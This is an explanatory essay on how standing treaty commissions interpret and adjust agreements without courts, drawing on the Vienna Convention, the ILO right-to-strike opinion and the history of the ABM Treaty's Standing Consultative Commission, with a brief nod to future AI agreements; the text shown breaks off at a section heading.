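# Standing treaty commissions: interpreting and adjusting agreements without courts, and their use for advanced AI

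## How treaties are interpreted, changed and disputed

A standing treaty commission is a permanent body where the parties to a treaty meet to apply it, settle what its words mean, or update its technical terms. Some commissions have two members and others have nearly every state in the world. Delegates speak for the governments bound by the treaty, which is the main difference from adjudication, where judges or arbitrators independent of the parties give a binding decision. Arms control treaties have mostly relied on commissions, while some treaties on trade, whaling and shared rivers combine a commission with a court or arbitrators. Anyone drafting an agreement on advanced AI would face the same choice, and the agreement's technical terms would need frequent revision.

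Whichever option the drafters choose, the general law of treaties still applies. Most of it is in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party can't excuse a failure to perform by citing its domestic law. So it matters a great deal exactly what a party has promised, and the parties often disagree about that.

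### Who may interpret, and by what rules

Governments, national courts and international organisations all interpret treaties when they apply them, and international courts do so when a case reaches them. One government's interpretation does not bind another, so where no court has power over the dispute, two incompatible interpretations can persist for decades.

Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention set out the rules for interpreting a treaty. According to the International Law Commission's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), these rules bind all states as customary law, including states that never joined the Convention. The Commission is a body of jurists that the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law. Its text, thirteen conclusions with a long commentary, is the fullest guide to how the parties themselves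 can shape a treaty's meaning after concluding it.

Under Article 31 an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context covers the preamble, the annexes and any side agreements that the parties made when they concluded the treaty. Article 31(3) then adds material that the interpreter must take into account together with the context:

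- (a) any later agreement between the parties about the interpretation of the treaty or the application of its provisions;
- (b) any later practice in applying the treaty that establishes the parties' agreement on what it means;
- (c) any other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties.

Article 32 allows an interpreter to use supplementary means, chiefly the negotiating record, to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31. The interpreter may use them to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Courts treat interpretation as one combined operation rather than a ranked series of steps.

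Points (a) and (b) are the legal basis for most interpretation by a standing commission. The Commission calls both "authentic" means of interpretation because they are objective evidence of what the parties understand the treaty to mean. An agreement under (a) requires a common act, such as a resolution or an exchange of letters, while parallel conduct can be enough under (b). In both cases the parties must share an understanding, know that they share it, and accept it, but they need not intend the agreement to be legally binding. A court must take such an agreement into account, so even a non-binding resolution can change the outcome of a case.

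However, "take into account" is weaker than "obey". The Commission's commentary quotes an investment tribunal that held, in a case against Peru, that it was not bound by the views of either state party and that it alone could decide the proper reading of the disputed article. *Assessing the Interpretive Authority of States* argues more broadly that international lawyers no longer see the parties' own reading as "naturally" decisive. That may be right for treaties with a busy court, but it matters much less for a treaty with no court, because nobody can overrule the parties.

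A state's silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. In the Beagle Channel arbitration, Chile had openly exercised jurisdiction over disputed islands, and the tribunal held Argentina's silence against it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, reached a different result in a river-island dispute between Botswana and Namibia. The parties had asked a joint commission of experts to establish certain facts, and one state had not reacted to the findings. The ICJ held that this silence did not create an agreement, because both sides had regarded the experts' work as preparation for a political decision. Unless the treaty creating a commission gives its technical experts' findings some legal effect, a government can ignore them without conceding anything.

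Once the parties have agreed on an interpretation, they can replace it together with a new one. The Commission concluded that a single party normally cannot cancel an agreed interpretation on its own, because good faith protects the expectations that the agreement created.

### What a few objectors can do

The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) is a recent test of these rules. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that brings together governments, employers and workers, had been split for more than thirty years over whether the convention protects a right to strike. The convention, which dates from 1948, protects the freedom of trade unions to organise their "activities" and "programmes" but does not contain the word "strike".

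The ILO's supervisory bodies gradually came to the view that the Convention nonetheless covers strikes. In 1959 they said only that a ban on strikes might run counter to the Convention, and in 1992 they stated their view plainly. Employers' representatives had been contesting that view since 1989. In 2012 the dispute stopped the committee that examines individual countries' compliance from discussing any cases. Negotiations failed, and in November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body referred the question to the ICJ.

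On 21 May 2026 the judges held, by ten votes to four as Third World Network reported, that the Convention protects the right to strike. Their reasoning matters more for standing commissions than the result. A significant majority of the parties had accepted the supervisory bodies' reading, but the judges found no agreement of the parties under Article 31(3)(b), because a number of others had objected over the years and four of the states taking part in the case (Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland) opposed it there. The judges instead reached the same reading through the ordinary meaning of "activities" and two widely ratified human rights covenants. They used the practice of the majority only as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32, to confirm that reading.

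So a party that objects to an interpretation can prevent it from becoming the agreed one, but a court may still rule against that party. Where there is no court, the objection stands, which is the normal situation for a commission that works by consensus.

### Interpretation, adjustment and amendment

An invented case helps distinguish the ways of changing what a treaty requires. Suppose forty states conclude a treaty that limits each of them to 100 "large" engines but does not define "large".

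Five years later, the parties meet and all accept a statement that "large" means more powerful than 500 kilowatts. This is an agreed interpretation. The parties now know which engines to count, though the treaty's wording is unchanged and no parliament has voted.

Later the parties conclude that 100 engines is too many. A clause in the treaty lets two-thirds of them lower the cap, and any party that objects within six months can opt out. They lower it to 80. This is an adjustment, and it takes effect without new ratification because the states accepted the clause when they ratified the treaty. Without the clause, the same cut would need an amendment.

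Then some parties propose that every state should admit foreign inspectors to its engine halls. This is a new duty, so it requires an amendment rather than a definition of a vague word or a reduction in a number, and governments must normally ratify an amendment at home. Under Articles 39 and 40 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, but unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment to a multilateral treaty does not bind a party that declines to join it. If 25 of the 40 parties ratify, those 25 must admit each other's inspectors. The old text still governs relations among the other 15, and between them and the 25.

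Treaties often contain both procedures. The Commission noted that changes to a treaty's main text mostly require ratification, while opt-out procedures commonly apply to annexes that need regular updating, such as lists of substances or species.

Ratifying a treaty amendment can take years. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, set emission limits for developed countries from 2008 to 2012. In December 2012, its parties adopted an amendment setting new limits for 2013 to 2020. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period, according to the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

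Delays like that give governments a strong reason to call an amendment an interpretation. In the engine example, the parties might "define" large as anything above 5 kilowatts, which would include some lawnmowers. Hardly anyone would call that an interpretation of the word "large". A harder case is a decision that the cap already implies a duty to let inspectors count the engines. There is an argument for it, since a cap that nobody can check achieves little and an interpreter has to consider the treaty's purpose. But a legislature that approved a limit on engines never approved foreign inspectors, and its members could fairly complain that the government had amended the treaty without their approval.

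There is no clear line between interpreting a treaty and amending it. In its Conclusion 7, the International Law Commission accepted that the parties' later agreements may narrow or widen the possible readings of a treaty, and it presumed that parties who adopt such an agreement mean to interpret the treaty, not to amend it. It also said that states have not generally recognised a power to amend a treaty through practice alone. The presumption favours treaty commissions because a court that wants to respect what the parties decided can usually find a way to call it interpretation.

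The climate opinion goes a long way in that direction. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, the parties aim to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. The judges acknowledged that the text makes 2°C the goal and 1.5°C an additional effort. But the parties had resolved at their meetings in 2021 and 2023 to pursue the lower figure, and had encouraged one another to set emission targets in line with it. The judges treated those decisions as later agreements under Article 31(3)(a) and concluded that 1.5°C is now the parties' "primary temperature goal". That is a reasonable account of what the governments had come to say, but the change of emphasis would be hard to derive from the 2015 text alone, and no state ratified it.

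### Decisions of conferences of parties

The judges relied there on the Commission's Conclusion 11, which deals with conferences of states parties, where the parties meet to review or implement their treaty. The legal effect of a conference's decisions depends primarily on the treaty and the conference's rules of procedure. Some treaties make these decisions binding. The climate opinion cites an article of the Paris Agreement that requires parties to supply the information specified in conference decisions when they submit their national climate plans. Where a treaty has no such provision, a decision can still count as an agreed interpretation to the extent that it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties" about what the treaty means, whatever the decision's form or the procedure used to adopt it.

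The words "in substance" mean that the form of a decision matters little, but the parties must actually agree on the interpretation. Lawyers at the International Maritime Organization, advising the parties to a convention on dumping waste at sea, thought that an agreed interpretation could take the form of a resolution or even a decision noted in the summary records of a meeting. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have gone furthest with this method. At their review conferences they have adopted, by consensus, a body of "additional understandings and agreements" that addresses every article of the treaty. But consensus means only that nobody formally objected. A delegation may keep quiet to avoid a confrontation, or because it finds the wording vague enough to accept, and then the parties have agreed on a text without agreeing on its meaning. A majority vote over open opposition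 is weaker still, because conflicting positions rule out an agreement of the parties.

Conclusion 11 does not cover meetings in which states act as members of an organ of an international organisation. The International Law Commission excluded the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the World Trade Organization on this ground, and described the International Whaling Commission as a borderline case. The exclusion makes little practical difference, because under Conclusion 12 the parties' agreement may also arise from the practice of an organisation.

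The conclusions are not a treaty. In a resolution of the same name adopted on 20 December 2018, the UN General Assembly took note of them and encouraged their wide distribution, neither of which creates any obligation. Their authority has come from use. Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025) examined the climate opinions of three international courts, including the ICJ, and found in them an unprecedented recognition of the legal significance of conference decisions.

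### When the ICJ can step in

The ICJ can decide a dispute between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. A handbook for governments from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs and its partners lists three ways to do so. The states can conclude a special agreement that refers a particular dispute to the ICJ. They can join a treaty with a clause that refers disputes to the ICJ. Or each can file a declaration recognising the ICJ's jurisdiction.

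Declarations have built-in limits, although they sound like the broadest of these. Australia's, in the register of the United Nations Treaty Collection, applies only towards "any other State accepting the same obligation", and only until Australia gives notice withdrawing it. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s and now appears in the register in brackets. Vermeer and Akande (2019), in *Prior Consent by States to the Jurisdiction of International Courts and Tribunals*, found that treaty clauses play the greater role in bringing cases to the ICJ. For most treaties, then, negotiators decide during drafting whether a court will be available, long before any dispute arises.

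An ICJ judgment in a case between states binds those states, but an advisory opinion is not binding. Only UN organs and authorised agencies, not states, can request one, and according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) they may choose whether to give effect to it. By that date the ICJ had heard 195 cases since 1946, including 30 requests for advisory opinions.

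Judges can give an advisory opinion without the consent of the states that disagree. Japan and Switzerland could argue against the right to strike, but they could not stop the judges from answering. However, only authorised bodies can request an opinion. The ILO could ask because it is a UN agency with the General Assembly's permission. A free-standing commission, like the one in the engine treaty, would have to persuade the General Assembly or another authorised body to ask for it. The answer may also come late and settle little. The ILO requested its opinion "urgently" and waited two and a half years, and the judges left open the content, limits and conditions of the right to strike. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reported that the ILO's Governing Body would next consider the matter at its November 2026 session.

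### Forms of standing commission

The simplest standing commission has two parties and acts only when both agree. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. If both governments accept a statement about what the treaty means, all the parties have agreed, so Article 31(3)(a) applies without any argument over whether silence or a majority vote counts as agreement. The weakness is that no third member can break the tie when the two disagree.

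Treaties with many parties tend to have a conference of all the parties, which meets every year or every few years. Some also have a governing council, a smaller group of states that acts between conferences, such as the OPCW's Executive Council. A council can move faster than a conference of nearly two hundred governments, but its reading of the treaty is not an agreement of all the parties unless the rest accept it, either openly or by staying silent when the circumstances call for a response.

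A compliance committee has a narrower job. It takes up compliance questions, in which one party asks another to explain conduct that may break the treaty, or a party admits that it is falling behind. It usually reports to the full conference. Some committees are made up of states, and others of individuals whom the states elect. The work also involves interpretation, because a committee must decide what a party promised before it can decide whether the party kept that promise. In the climate opinion, the judges described the conference of the parties and a subsidiary compliance body together as a framework that serves to clarify the parties' obligations.

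Human rights treaty bodies, which people often confuse with standing commissions, are made up of independent experts who serve in a personal capacity. One example is the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its experts can tell a government that it has broken the treaty without that government's agreement, which a two-party commission can never do. However, they cannot speak for the parties. Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 13, no one may presume from a state's silence that it has accepted an expert body's reading. The ICJ gives "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretations but insists that it has no duty to follow them.

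The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association fits neither description. Its 18 members serve as individuals but are drawn equally from the government, employer and worker groups of the Governing Body. The judges in the right-to-strike opinion accepted that the ILO's supervisory bodies differ from ordinary expert committees, but decided that they could still give those bodies "great weight".

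## The Standing Consultative Commission of the ABM Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming nuclear missiles. It consists of interceptor missiles, the launchers that fire them, and radars that find the target and guide the interceptor. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on such systems, and many officials feared that an effective one would tempt the country that had it to strike first, or at least lead the other side to build more missiles. Under the ABM Treaty of 26 May 1972, the two countries gave up nationwide missile defence. Each could keep two sites with up to 100 launchers apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut that to one site. The same day, they also signed the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of offensive missile launchers on each side for five years. Both agreements came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks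 (SALT).

The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each side relied on its national technical means, which could count missile silos and detect an operating radar but couldn't show what the radar's operators were trying to do, so officials expected arguments. According to a White House paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, the Americans proposed a forum for compliance questions in November 1969, in the second week of the talks. The Soviets liked the idea, and the two delegations agreed early on the text of Article XIII, as the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976) records.

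### Tasks and rules

Article XIII gave the commission seven tasks. Robert Buchheim, then the US commissioner, set them out in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979):

- consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous";
- exchange, voluntarily, any information that either side thinks necessary for confidence in compliance;
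- consider unintended interference with national technical means;
- consider changes in the strategic situation that affect the treaty;
- agree on procedures and dates for destroying or dismantling ABM equipment;
- consider proposals to make the treaty more viable, including amendments;
- consider further limits on strategic arms.

The wording about ambiguity mattered in practice because it let a government ask about something odd without alleging a breach. Most of the other verbs gave the commission little authority. It could "consider" almost any question, for example, but could not rule on it. *SCC*, a 1985 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that the commission had no power to enforce or punish and could succeed only when the leaders of both countries wanted a settlement.

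The *Memorandum of Understanding*, which the U.S. and Soviet governments signed on 21 December 1972, set the commission's basic rules. Each government was to appoint a commissioner and a deputy, with whatever staff they needed. The commission was to meet at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either commissioner could call an extra session on reasonable notice. The first American commissioner, Sidney Graybeal, had spent fourteen years at the CIA studying foreign missiles. His Soviet counterpart, G. I. Ustinov, was a general.

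Confidentiality was harder to agree on. The U.S. SALT Delegation's *Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) shows that three days before the signing, a Soviet negotiator was still offering to accept paragraph 8 of the draft regulations if the Americans gave way on the document's title and on a label marking it as a draft. Graybeal refused. The commissioners signed the regulations in May 1973. Under paragraph 8, the proceedings are private, and the commission may publish them only if both commissioners consent. Graybeal later told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that neither commissioner could veto a government's decision to publish, but that assurance rested on the negotiating record and is not in the regulations. The Soviet Union objected when the United States released a report on Soviet compliance in February 1978.

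The commission spent most of its time on procedures and, according to Buchheim, only a small fraction on compliance questions. By June 1974 the commissioners had worked out two protocols on how to dismantle surplus weapons. A later text, the commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Section III, Paragraph 5 of the Procedures*, set a one-year limit for dismantling an ABM radar that a side was replacing. The Americans wanted a dismantled missile silo launcher to take longer to restore than a new one would take to build. Graybeal estimated that they got about 80 per cent of what they had asked for, although only the Soviets had launchers to dismantle at that point.

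The Senate discussed the legal force of these procedures in 1979. The Soviets had missed a four-month deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers, and Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether violating the procedures meant violating the underlying agreement. Raymond McCrory of the CIA replied that he was not a lawyer. Graybeal said the procedures bound both countries like any other international agreement, and that the missed deadline was the one clear Soviet violation he knew of. Yet the Senate had never voted on the procedures. Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko, who ran the two countries' diplomacy, had signed them, and the executive branch sent them to Congress for information only, arguing that they set no new limits on weapons.

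### The SA-5 radar

The SA-5 was a Soviet missile system for shooting down aircraft. The Soviet Union had a huge network of air-defence missiles, and if it could convert them to hit ballistic missiles, the limit of 100 ABM launchers would have little effect. Article VI of the treaty therefore forbids giving air-defence equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles or testing it "in an ABM mode".

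During 1973 and 1974, US intelligence saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles. Kissinger (1975), in *Meeting of the National Security Council*, told President Gerald Ford that the Soviets had been operating such a radar routinely since April 1974 during missile tests at Sary Shagan, their ABM test range in Kazakhstan. They might have been upgrading the SA-5, or just using the radar to take measurements during the tests, a normal practice at test ranges.

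In Washington, the intelligence agencies established the facts, an interagency group set out the options, and the President decided whether to raise the matter. This took time, and Graybeal thought it should, because officials had to protect intelligence sources and check whether an American programme was open to the same complaint, a risk he raised with the senators.

The commission held a special session from 28 January to 13 February 1975 at the request of the United States. The American delegation raised four questions and left the SA-5 until last, so the Soviets had no chance to reply before the session closed. Ford's advisers reviewed the case again on 5 March. In the minutes of the National Security Council (1975), CIA director William Colby called it the closest thing to a technical violation the United States had found, while defence secretary James Schlesinger called it "a true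 ambiguity". Kissinger pointed out that the Americans' own unilateral statement of April 1972, on what they understood by testing in an ABM mode, had exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation. The Soviet radar might therefore breach the treaty while being consistent with the American interpretation of it.

The Soviets used this in their reply. They maintained that no air-defence radar had undergone ABM testing and that the treaty did not limit the use of other radars for range safety or instrumentation. Soon afterwards, the Americans saw the activity stop.

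That was a good result for the United States, which cared more about halting a possible upgrade than about getting an admission. But the two governments had not agreed on what the radar had been doing, and the disputed phrase was as vague as before.

### What "tested in an ABM mode" meant

The treaty used the phrase in two articles but did not define it. Article II used it to help define which missiles, launchers and radars counted as ABM components, and so fell under the limits on numbers and locations. Article VI used it to restrict what either party could do with other equipment. A radar near a test range will often pick up a passing missile, and it was unclear whether that made it an ABM radar.

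Graybeal warned that a precise limit invites the other side to design around it, while general language leaves more room to challenge what that side does. Kissinger had told Ford much the same. But the other side can also use general language to defend itself, as the Soviets had over the SA-5.

After discussions in 1977 and 1978, the commissioners settled on a definition. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI*, dated 1 November 1978, these count as tested in an ABM mode:

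- an interceptor, if an ABM radar guided it and it either intercepted a strategic missile, successfully or not, or came from an ABM launcher;
- a launcher, if it has fired an ABM interceptor;
- a radar, if it has tracked and guided an ABM interceptor, or has tracked a strategic missile in conjunction with an ABM radar that was guiding one.

A practice target counts as a strategic missile if it flies like one. The definition excludes radars used for early warning, for tracking objects in space or for national technical means, and radars built and used only as test instruments. It also excludes a radar if a missile only passed through its field of view during normal operation.

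On its own, that definition might not have covered the SA-5 radar. The commissioners dealt with the radar in a separate section, which barred both sides from using air-defence radars to take measurements of strategic missiles at test ranges. The Americans thus gave up part of the exemption they had written in 1972, which had helped the Soviets defend the practice they were now agreeing to stop.

The two sides also promised not to test air-defence and ABM equipment at the same time at the same range. But the same section placed no limit on using air-defence radars to protect a range from aircraft, so a side that ran one during an ABM test could say it was watching for intruders.

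The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985), signed on 6 June, narrowed the gap by basing the rule on timing instead of purpose. A party may not launch a strategic missile towards such a range, or an ABM interceptor at it, while air-defence equipment there is operating, whatever the equipment is for. The only exception is when a hostile or unidentified aircraft appears unexpectedly, in which case the party must notify the other within thirty days and describe what happened. The other side no longer had to guess a radar crew's purpose and needed only to establish that the launch took place while the equipment was operating.

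Both texts show what agreed interpretation can do when two governments want it to work. They also go somewhat beyond interpretation. The treaty's wording did not require anyone to report an unidentified aircraft, and two commissioners created that duty by signing a page and a half. But the process was slow. The Americans had seen the need for a definition in April 1972, and the last piece came thirteen years later. Even then it covered only tests with a missile in flight, and in 1988 American officials were still complaining about two other kinds of simultaneous operation that it did not cover.

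### The rest of the record

A State Department report from July 1979, printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing, lists the questions each side had raised. Governments seldom publish a confidential commission's work in such detail. Some of the questions concern the Interim Agreement, which the commission also oversaw. The two sides handled a few of them partly in the talks on SALT II, the follow-on treaty then before the Senate.

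| Raised by | Question | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| US | New silos of an unfamiliar design at missile fields | The Soviets called them launch-control posts; US intelligence came to agree, and Washington closed the matter in 1977 |
| US | Growing concealment of weapons programmes | By early 1975 the pattern had stopped expanding |
| US | The SS-19, a "light" missile much bigger than its predecessor | Washington found no breach; the SALT II negotiators took up the size limit |
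| US | The SA-5 radar | The activity stopped |
| US | A Soviet notice that overstated how fully test launchers had come down | Washington asked for more care in future |
| US | A new ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | The Soviets said the test range there predated the treaty; both sides recorded this in 1978 |
| US | Late dismantling of 41 old missile launchers | The Soviets admitted it before the US could raise it, and set a new date |
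| US | A large net over a silo at a test range | The Soviets denied that the rule applied, then removed the net |
| USSR | Shelters over Minuteman missile silos | The US shrank them by almost half, then stopped using them in 1979 |
| USSR | 177 disused Atlas and Titan I launchers | The US described their condition; the SALT II text excluded them |
| USSR | A radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | The US explained its purpose and believed the concern had gone |
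| USSR | Press leaks about the commission | Both sides restated their views |
| USSR | Incomplete dismantling of an ABM site in Montana | The US showed before-and-after photographs |
| USSR | Large early-warning radars in the US | The US supplied technical data, and the Soviets took note |

Graybeal thought that only the Minuteman shelters really worried the Soviets, and that Moscow raised most of its other complaints to match the number of American ones. Buchheim agreed that the Soviets insisted on nearly equal time for their complaints. Still, the shelters show that the commission could change American behaviour too, because the United States gave them up without ever accepting that they broke the agreement.

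Almost every question ended with one side stopping or explaining the activity. The two sides rarely admitted a breach, and the main exception was Moscow's admission of the late dismantling. One of the CIA officers at the hearing thought that even this admission would have been painful and must have needed approval at the highest level.

### Quiet settlement and its critics

The commissioners believed that privacy made this possible. Buchheim told the senators that the Soviets would put up with almost any accusation behind closed doors, where the word "cheating" did come up. But they could not stand hearing it in public, he said, and he doubted that Americans would like it any better. Graybeal added that a government could clear up an odd finding in private before outsiders decided that the treaty was falling apart.

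Critics thought the commission was explaining violations away. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) argued that Washington had become absorbed in legal detail and was missing what the whole pattern revealed about Soviet intentions. It objected that the State Department had passed over "minor procedural discrepancies" at dismantled silos, which might teach Moscow that it could take small advantages. It also emphasised the SS-19, whose volume was about 100 cubic metres, compared with 69 for the missile it replaced. The two sides had agreed that silo dimensions could grow by up to 15 per cent. If that applied to both depth and diameter, a silo's volume could grow by about 52 per cent.

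The complaint about the SS-19 is fair, but the negotiators of 1972 were responsible for the problem. They had failed to get an agreed definition of a "heavy" missile and had instead issued another unilateral statement, which the Soviets immediately rejected. Schlesinger told the National Security Council that such statements "make you feel good, but not much else". The commission could not enforce a limit that the Soviets had never accepted.

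Objections to secrecy were harder to answer. Muskie, who was not hostile to arms control, observed that voters will believe a specific charge over a general assurance that all is well if nobody answers the charge specifically. Senator John Glenn feared that a president who had spent months selling a treaty would be reluctant to report that the other side was breaking it. Graybeal replied that an unresolved suspicion would damage the treaty more than an early question. He may have been right about the incentives, but the public could not check. Six congressional committees received the understandings that the commission reached, but not the minutes of the American group that worked out which questions to raise.

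When Ronald Reagan's administration took office in 1981, several of its senior officials shared the critics' view. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* found that the commission's role was "heavily downplayed" throughout Reagan's first term. In 1985 defence secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* reported that year that many in the administration wanted to scrap the commission.

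A former arms control official who openly opposed the policy wrote in *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, published in the Los Angeles Times at the end of 1986, that Weinberger had ordered the US commissioner, General Richard Ellis, to accuse the Soviets of violations and do nothing else. Reagan himself, in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Foreign Relations of the United States), pointed to "extensive exchanges" on Soviet noncompliance in the commission. The commission could still strike a technical bargain, and the two commissioners signed the understanding on concurrent operations in the year of Weinberger's attack. The understanding did not satisfy Symms, who that autumn urged Reagan in *Letter from Steve Symms to the President* to call Soviet concurrent testing a violation instead of a "highly probable" violation.

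### Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 the United States began asking about a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Article VI required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of the country and face outward, where they could detect incoming missiles but would be badly placed to direct a defence of the interior. Large radars take years to build, so a government planning to break out of the treaty would have to start with them.

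*National Security Decision Directive 313*, the 1988 instructions for American negotiators published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, sets out the American case against the radar. The radar stood more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory towards a coast 4,600 kilometres away. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed radars for that purpose anywhere. The Americans answered that its builders had angled it to watch the horizon, that it would rarely have a useful view of satellites, and that it filled a gap in Soviet missile-warning coverage.

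Some outsiders thought a deal was within reach. Pike, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in 1984, saw an isolated case that the two sides could resolve in several ways, and noted that the Soviets had already made offers. Moscow later slowed construction and tried to trade concessions on the radar for concessions on Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, where the United States was replacing old warning radars with a far more capable type. Washington refused to link them. It argued that the treaty protected sites in use before 1972, even if the equipment on them was new. That is arguable, since the treaty does not address modernising the radars at those sites.

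By 1988 the commission was barely functioning. The American delegation to a review of the treaty had instructions to press for the demolition of Krasnoyarsk but not to negotiate over compliance, join technical discussions, or discuss "the precise legal meanings" of the articles. It was also to argue that the commission could skip its second session that year, although the founding memorandum required two. Yet the instructions relied on the commission's earlier work. The charge that the Soviets had illegally moved ABM radars to Gomel rested on the 1978 Agreed Statement, and so did part of the defence of American tests.

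The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded in October 1989 that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty, and the Soviets dismantled the radar. The concession resulted from Mikhail Gorbachev's change of foreign policy and had little to do with the commission.

The Krasnoyarsk dispute was probably poorly suited to quiet settlement. A crew can switch off an SA-5 radar overnight, or take down a net, without anyone having to admit anything. But the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty because of where it stood and which way it faced, so only demolition could fix the violation. No Soviet leader could order that and pretend that nothing had been wrong. Hostility in Washington made a deal less likely, but a friendlier administration would have faced the same difficulty.

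### The broad reading

While the Reagan administration was accusing Moscow of breaking the treaty, it was also revising its own view of what the treaty allowed. In March 1983 Reagan had launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included lasers and space-based weapons. Article V banned developing and testing, as well as deploying, ABM systems based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile land platforms.

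The dispute was about how Article V fits with two other passages. Article II describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On the traditional, "narrow" reading, the word "currently" means that these components are only examples, so Article V also covers a laser in orbit. But an agreed statement attached to the treaty deals separately with future systems based on "other physical principles", and makes limits on them subject to discussion in the commission and agreement between the parties. Supporters of the "broad" reading argued that this statement would be unnecessary if the treaty already covered such systems. In their view, the parties could develop and test lasers anywhere, including in space, and needed agreement only to deploy them. Defenders of the narrow reading replied that the statement concerned lasers at fixed sites on land, where Article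 V did not apply.

Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, announced the broad reading on television in October 1985. After protests from Congress and American allies, Secretary of State George Shultz said the broad reading was legally justified but the programme would keep to the narrow one for the time being. The administration repeated its claim in the 1988 instructions printed in the Foreign Relations of the United States, which state that the treaty does not prohibit developing and testing such systems "regardless of basing mode".

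The administration's textual argument was not absurd, but its procedure is much harder to defend. The treaty had assigned limits on exotic systems to the commission, where the Soviets would have had a say, and they rejected the new reading when they heard of it. The definition of "tested in an ABM mode" had required both parties' signatures, but the administration was now trying to loosen U.S. obligations on its own.

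Many senators also felt cheated, because they believed the Nixon administration had presented the narrow reading when it sought their consent in 1972. When the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in May 1988, it attached a condition that the United States must interpret that treaty according to the understanding the President and the Senate shared at the time of consent. The United States may not "agree to or adopt" a different interpretation unless the Senate consents to a new treaty or protocol, or Congress passes a law.

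The condition applied to the new treaty, not to the ABM Treaty, but the Senate attached similar terms to later treaties. The Senate meant to stop a president from reinterpreting a treaty alone, but the words "agree to" also cover a new interpretation that an American commissioner and a foreign counterpart accept together. Since then, American delegates to standing commissions have had to consider whether a proposed interpretation matches what the Senate was told.

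### Demarcation and withdrawal

The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993. By then the United States wanted defences against short-range missiles like the Scuds Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty limited only defences against strategic missiles, but a good enough defence against short-range missiles can also stop some strategic ones. The SA-5 had raised the same problem, except that the defences in question were now American. The Soviet Union had also broken up, and it was unclear which of its successors were parties to the treaty.

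The commission worked on both questions for about four years. In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a package in New York. One text recognised the four successor states as parties. Two others set the "demarcation" between permitted and limited defences. A system whose interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second complied with the treaty if it was not tested against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Systems with faster interceptors were subject to the same limits on test targets, but the parties could not agree on a general rule for them and left each government to judge whether its own systems complied.

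These texts resemble the 1978 Agreed Statement because they use numbers to define the same words in Article VI. In the 1970s, two commissioners' signatures might have been enough to bring them into force, but by 1997 Congress was insisting that the Senate vote on them. Republican leaders in the Senate opposed the ABM Treaty itself, and Bill Clinton, facing likely defeat, never submitted the package. Russia's parliament approved it in 2000, but it never took effect because the United States did not ratify it.

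On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required for withdrawal. Article XV allowed a party to leave if it decided for itself that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty and the commission both ended on 13 June 2002.

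## The commissions of the INF, START and New START treaties

Several later arms treaties between Washington and Moscow also created commissions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and set up the Special Verification Commission. START I, a 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, set up the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. New START, signed in 2010, set lower limits and created the Bilateral Consultative Commission.

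These three treaties let each side inspect the other's bases, which the ABM Treaty did not. Inspections need hundreds of small rules, such as where inspectors may land and which instruments they may bring. Some of those rules were bound to turn out wrong or go out of date, and neither government wanted to go back to its legislature to change a technical detail such as the specification of a radiation detector. So the negotiators let the commissions change technical rules themselves.

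### Changes without amendment

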